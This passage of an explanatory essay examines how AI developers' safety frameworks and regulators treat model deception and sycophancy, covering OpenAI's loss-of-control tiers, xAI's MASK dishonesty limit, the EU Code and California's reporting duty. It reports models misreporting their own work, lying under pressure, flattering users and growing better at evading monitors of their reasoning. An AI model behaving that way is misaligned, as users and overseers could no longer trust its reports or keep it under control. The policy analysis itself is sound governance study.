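Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside reviewers with private access can therefore correct a public report in either direction. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announces a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish. The pilot should improve the evidence, but assessing a model is different from deciding whether to release it.

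Jackson thinks the decision shouldn't belong to a private company. He gives OpenAI credit for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, but points out that developers have strong financial reasons to have the best model on the market and that a competitor may take advantage of any delay. He wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. The case partly supports him, because a less cautious company with the same scores could have released the model without anyone outside knowing how it compared with the last one. But government assessors would still need a standard, and they would have the same trouble deciding where to set it.

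### What the written frameworks cover

Most thresholds in developers' published safety frameworks concern capabilities (what a model can do) rather than traits (what it tends to do).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives an example. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response and then released the model.

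The rule for that decision is public, though applying it took judgement. No equivalent public rule covered GPT-6.1 Astra's deception. The responses also differed, probably because a filter can stop many users from misusing a skill, whereas an agent that misreports its own work can fail any user who makes an ordinary request.

Traits have a larger place in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It defines three tiers for "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model:

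| Tier | Skill and autonomy | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably, but not as well as an expert | Deceives in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios |
| 2 | Roughly equals an expert on long, complex tasks | Can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out evasion of human control |

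Even here, the tiers mostly measure how well a model could deceive, not how often it does. A model could lie clumsily to users every day and stay in Tier 1. One that could lie undetected would meet the description of deception in Tier 2, even if it never lied. GPT-6.1 Astra wouldn't have changed tier just by misreporting its work more often. GPT-6.2 Astra's greater skill at evading monitors does move it towards Tier 2, and OpenAI released it.

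The ability to deceive is worth tracking because a skilled deceiver can do more damage, is harder to catch, and makes low deception scores on honesty tests less convincing. But a developer can't use a framework that tracks only ability to decide how much actual deception to accept. OpenAI describes these tiers, except those for AI self-improvement, as exploratory and expects they may change substantially.

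The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers only severe harms, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Flattery that slightly worsens the decisions of millions of people would probably never qualify, because no single incident would be large enough. OpenAI could have followed the framework and still released the GPT-4o update.

OpenAI's procedure for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is more useful for traits. OpenAI chooses test scores in advance that indicate a possible crossing, then considers other evidence, such as expert testing, and makes a "holistic judgment". It has sometimes treated a model as over a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out a crossing. In statistical terms, the whole confidence interval has to be below the limit before the model counts as under it. OpenAI could apply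 the same rule to deception, but would then have to say how much deception the tests must rule out.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also addresses misalignment by assessing a model's abilities. It considers whether the model's situational awareness and stealth are good enough that Google DeepMind can no longer rule out the model undermining human control. Like OpenAI's tiers, this is a warning that ordinary tests may stop working, and it sets no limit on how often the model misbehaves.

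The clearest exception is the 2025 framework from xAI, the developer of Grok, which requires a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. An absolute limit like this is easy to check, but xAI gave no public justification for it based on ordinary models' scores, known bad cases, harm or costs.

Few frameworks have limits that anyone could check this way. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment, compared the frameworks of twelve companies with practices from other safety-critical industries, and no framework scored above 35%. The companies generally failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development.

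Senior staff can also overrule the process. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* makes even capability thresholds partly relative to competitors, because it allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

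### What regulators require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers and to decide before release whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities, the Code's term for traits. The Code lists several propensities that developers should consider when identifying risks, including lawlessness, misalignment with human intentions and resistance to having goals changed.

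A developer can therefore comply by using tiers based only on capabilities, as long as it has considered traits somewhere in its assessment. The Code lets each developer choose where to set its tiers, so two companies could set very different limits for the same risk. This flexibility is understandable while the tests change every few months, but it means the Code regulates how developers decide much more than what they decide.

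California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. It treats deception as an event to report rather than a score. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, the developer must report it to the state. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. This reporting duty avoids having to choose a threshold percentage, but it applies only after a model has deceived its developer outside such a test and someone has noticed.

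### Whether to publish numerical limits

Neither law requires developers to publish a maximum rate of deception or sycophancy, and people who want safe models can reasonably disagree about whether developers should publish one.

The main argument for publishing a limit before testing is accountability. If OpenAI had announced that a new model could misreport its work in no more than, for example, 2% of tasks, outsiders could check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. As it is, they can see only that OpenAI rejected one model and accepted another. A limit announced in advance is also harder to relax when a release is commercially important, and staff who want to delay the release can cite it.

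Published limits would also let customers and regulators compare developers, if the developers all used the same test. Otherwise the comparison would favor whichever company wrote the easiest test.

The first objection is that a number can look much more precise than it is. Changing the judge model can be enough to move a model across a limit, and a score just below the limit may not show that the true rate is below it. According to xAI's model cards, the dishonesty rate on MASK rose from 0.43 for Grok 4 to as much as 0.49 for Grok 4.1, still under the limit of 0.50. Even with 1,000 independent prompts, the 95% interval around 0.49 would run from about 0.46 to 0.52, which includes rates above the limit.

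The same example suggests another danger, that a company can present a poor result as a pass. A model that lies in nearly half of such tests would alarm many people, even if its developer had announced that this was acceptable. But because xAI published its limit, critics can object to the standard as well as the score.

The second objection is that developers would train their models to pass. The risk is greatest when the test is public, as MASK is, because training on similar prompts can lower the score without making the model more honest elsewhere. A developer could also pick gentler scenarios or stop testing once it had a result below the limit. Keeping the limit secret does little to prevent this, because the developer's own staff are best placed to train to the test and already know the limit. Keeping the scenarios secret from them would help more. An outside body such as the UK's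 AI Security Institute could hold back scenarios, just as driving examiners publish the number of faults that fail a candidate but not the route.

Publishing a limit can also discourage developers from looking for problems. A company that must withhold any model with a deception rate above 2% has a reason not to build a test that finds more deception. OpenAI complained that its earlier tests missed failures that appeared in actual use, and a rule that penalized it for building better tests would be counterproductive. Developers should therefore be able to revise a limit when the test improves, as long as they rescore earlier models on the new test and publish both sets of results.

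These objections are much stronger against a number that automatically blocks a release than against one that triggers further work. OpenAI already sets performance levels in advance for its capability tests and then considers other evidence, so it evidently thinks an imperfect number can be useful. A developer could do the same by publishing a rate for each important trait. If a model exceeded that rate, the developer would retest it, have people read the transcripts, and publicly explain any decision to release it anyway. Along with the rate, the developer would have to publish which judge it uses, how many transcripts it scores and how it treats borderline results. Staff could still use their judgement, but readers would know when they had made an exception.

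Some of the detail could go to regulators instead of the public. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of a fuller document that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code. A regulator with the full limits and results could check whether a company applied the same standard to two successive models, without revealing the test to others who might train on it. That would provide much of the accountability, though users would have to trust the regulator to object if the company relaxed its standard.
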